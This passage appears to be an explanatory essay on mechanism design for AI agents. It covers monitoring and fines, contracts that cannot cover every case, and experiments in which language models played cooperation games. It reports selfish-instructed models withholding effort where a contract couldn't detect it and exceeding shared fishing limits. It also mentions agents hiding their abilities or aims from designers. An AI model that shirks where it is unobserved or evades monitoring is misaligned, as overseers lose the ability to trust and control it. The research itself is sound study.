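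The condition also assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If breaking a rule gains an agent 10 and the monitor catches half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 20. A rule that a rescuer must follow its private signal is harder still to enforce, because a monitor that sees which door the rescuer chose can't tell whether it followed the signal. If the victim's position later becomes known, one wrong door still doesn't show a violation, but the monitor can check a long record. A rescuer who follows its signals should be right in about 80 of 100 cases, and one who always goes left in about 50.

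*Institutional AI* presents the idea without testing it, and leaves an application to price collusion to a companion paper. The designer must also predict how agents will respond, which is difficult, especially if the agents hide their abilities or aims. According to Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris address this problem in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which models AI agents only through their preferences, beliefs and incentives.

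### When a contract can't cover every case

Contracts can depend only on what the parties can describe and verify. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) represents this limit by sorting the possible states of the world into cells. A contract can depend on the cell but not on the state within it. If different states in a cell require different joint actions, no single instruction is best in all of them.

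They prove that self-interested agents then fall short of the best total welfare under every contract the model allows, even in the best available equilibrium. But the proof assumes strict incontractibility, which means that under every such contract, there are states with positive probability in which no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the main question is how often it holds.

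The theorem's conclusion can fail even when the designer knows very little. If the rescuers' employer can observe the team's total reward and pay each rescuer a share of it, the team's best joint policy is an equilibrium, even though the employer never sees the rescuers' signals. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply if contracts can cover everything, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider complete contracts unrealistic.

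They also tested five language models on the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if neither did. In the harder versions, players also chose between high and low effort, and this choice was hidden, so a contract's terms couldn't depend on it. Some models received instructions to maximise their own payoff ("selfish"), some to maximise the group's ("prosocial"), and some received neither instruction. The table shows the average welfare scores, out of 100.

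| Game and contract | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced agreement | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced agreement | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced contract | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

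Under enforced contracts, selfish models mostly cooperated but withheld effort where the contract couldn't detect it. In the simpler games without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial models shrank to 16 points, which was not statistically significant. The smaller gap supports the idea that hidden actions limit what contracts can do.

The high scores of the prosocial models are less surprising, since they were instructed to pursue the quantity that the score measures. The middle column is more informative about ordinary models. With an agreement, even an unenforced one, models without special instructions did almost as well as the prosocial models.

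In a second experiment, groups of models fished from a shared pond. Enforced contracts didn't increase the total catch, partly because the models set their fishing limits too low and rarely revised them. Selfish models still tried to exceed the limit in 28 per cent of rounds.

Huang and colleagues conclude that designers should build agents that care about others' welfare. In their model, such an agent maximises uᵢ + λW, where uᵢ is its own payoff, W is the total payoff and λ is the weight it gives to the total. A single selfish agent can exploit a group of these agents, so they need some way to verify each other's values. As λ grows, the agents come closer to sharing one reward. Once they share it fully, they have no reason to deceive each other, but if each still sees only its own observations, their problem is again a Dec-POMDP.
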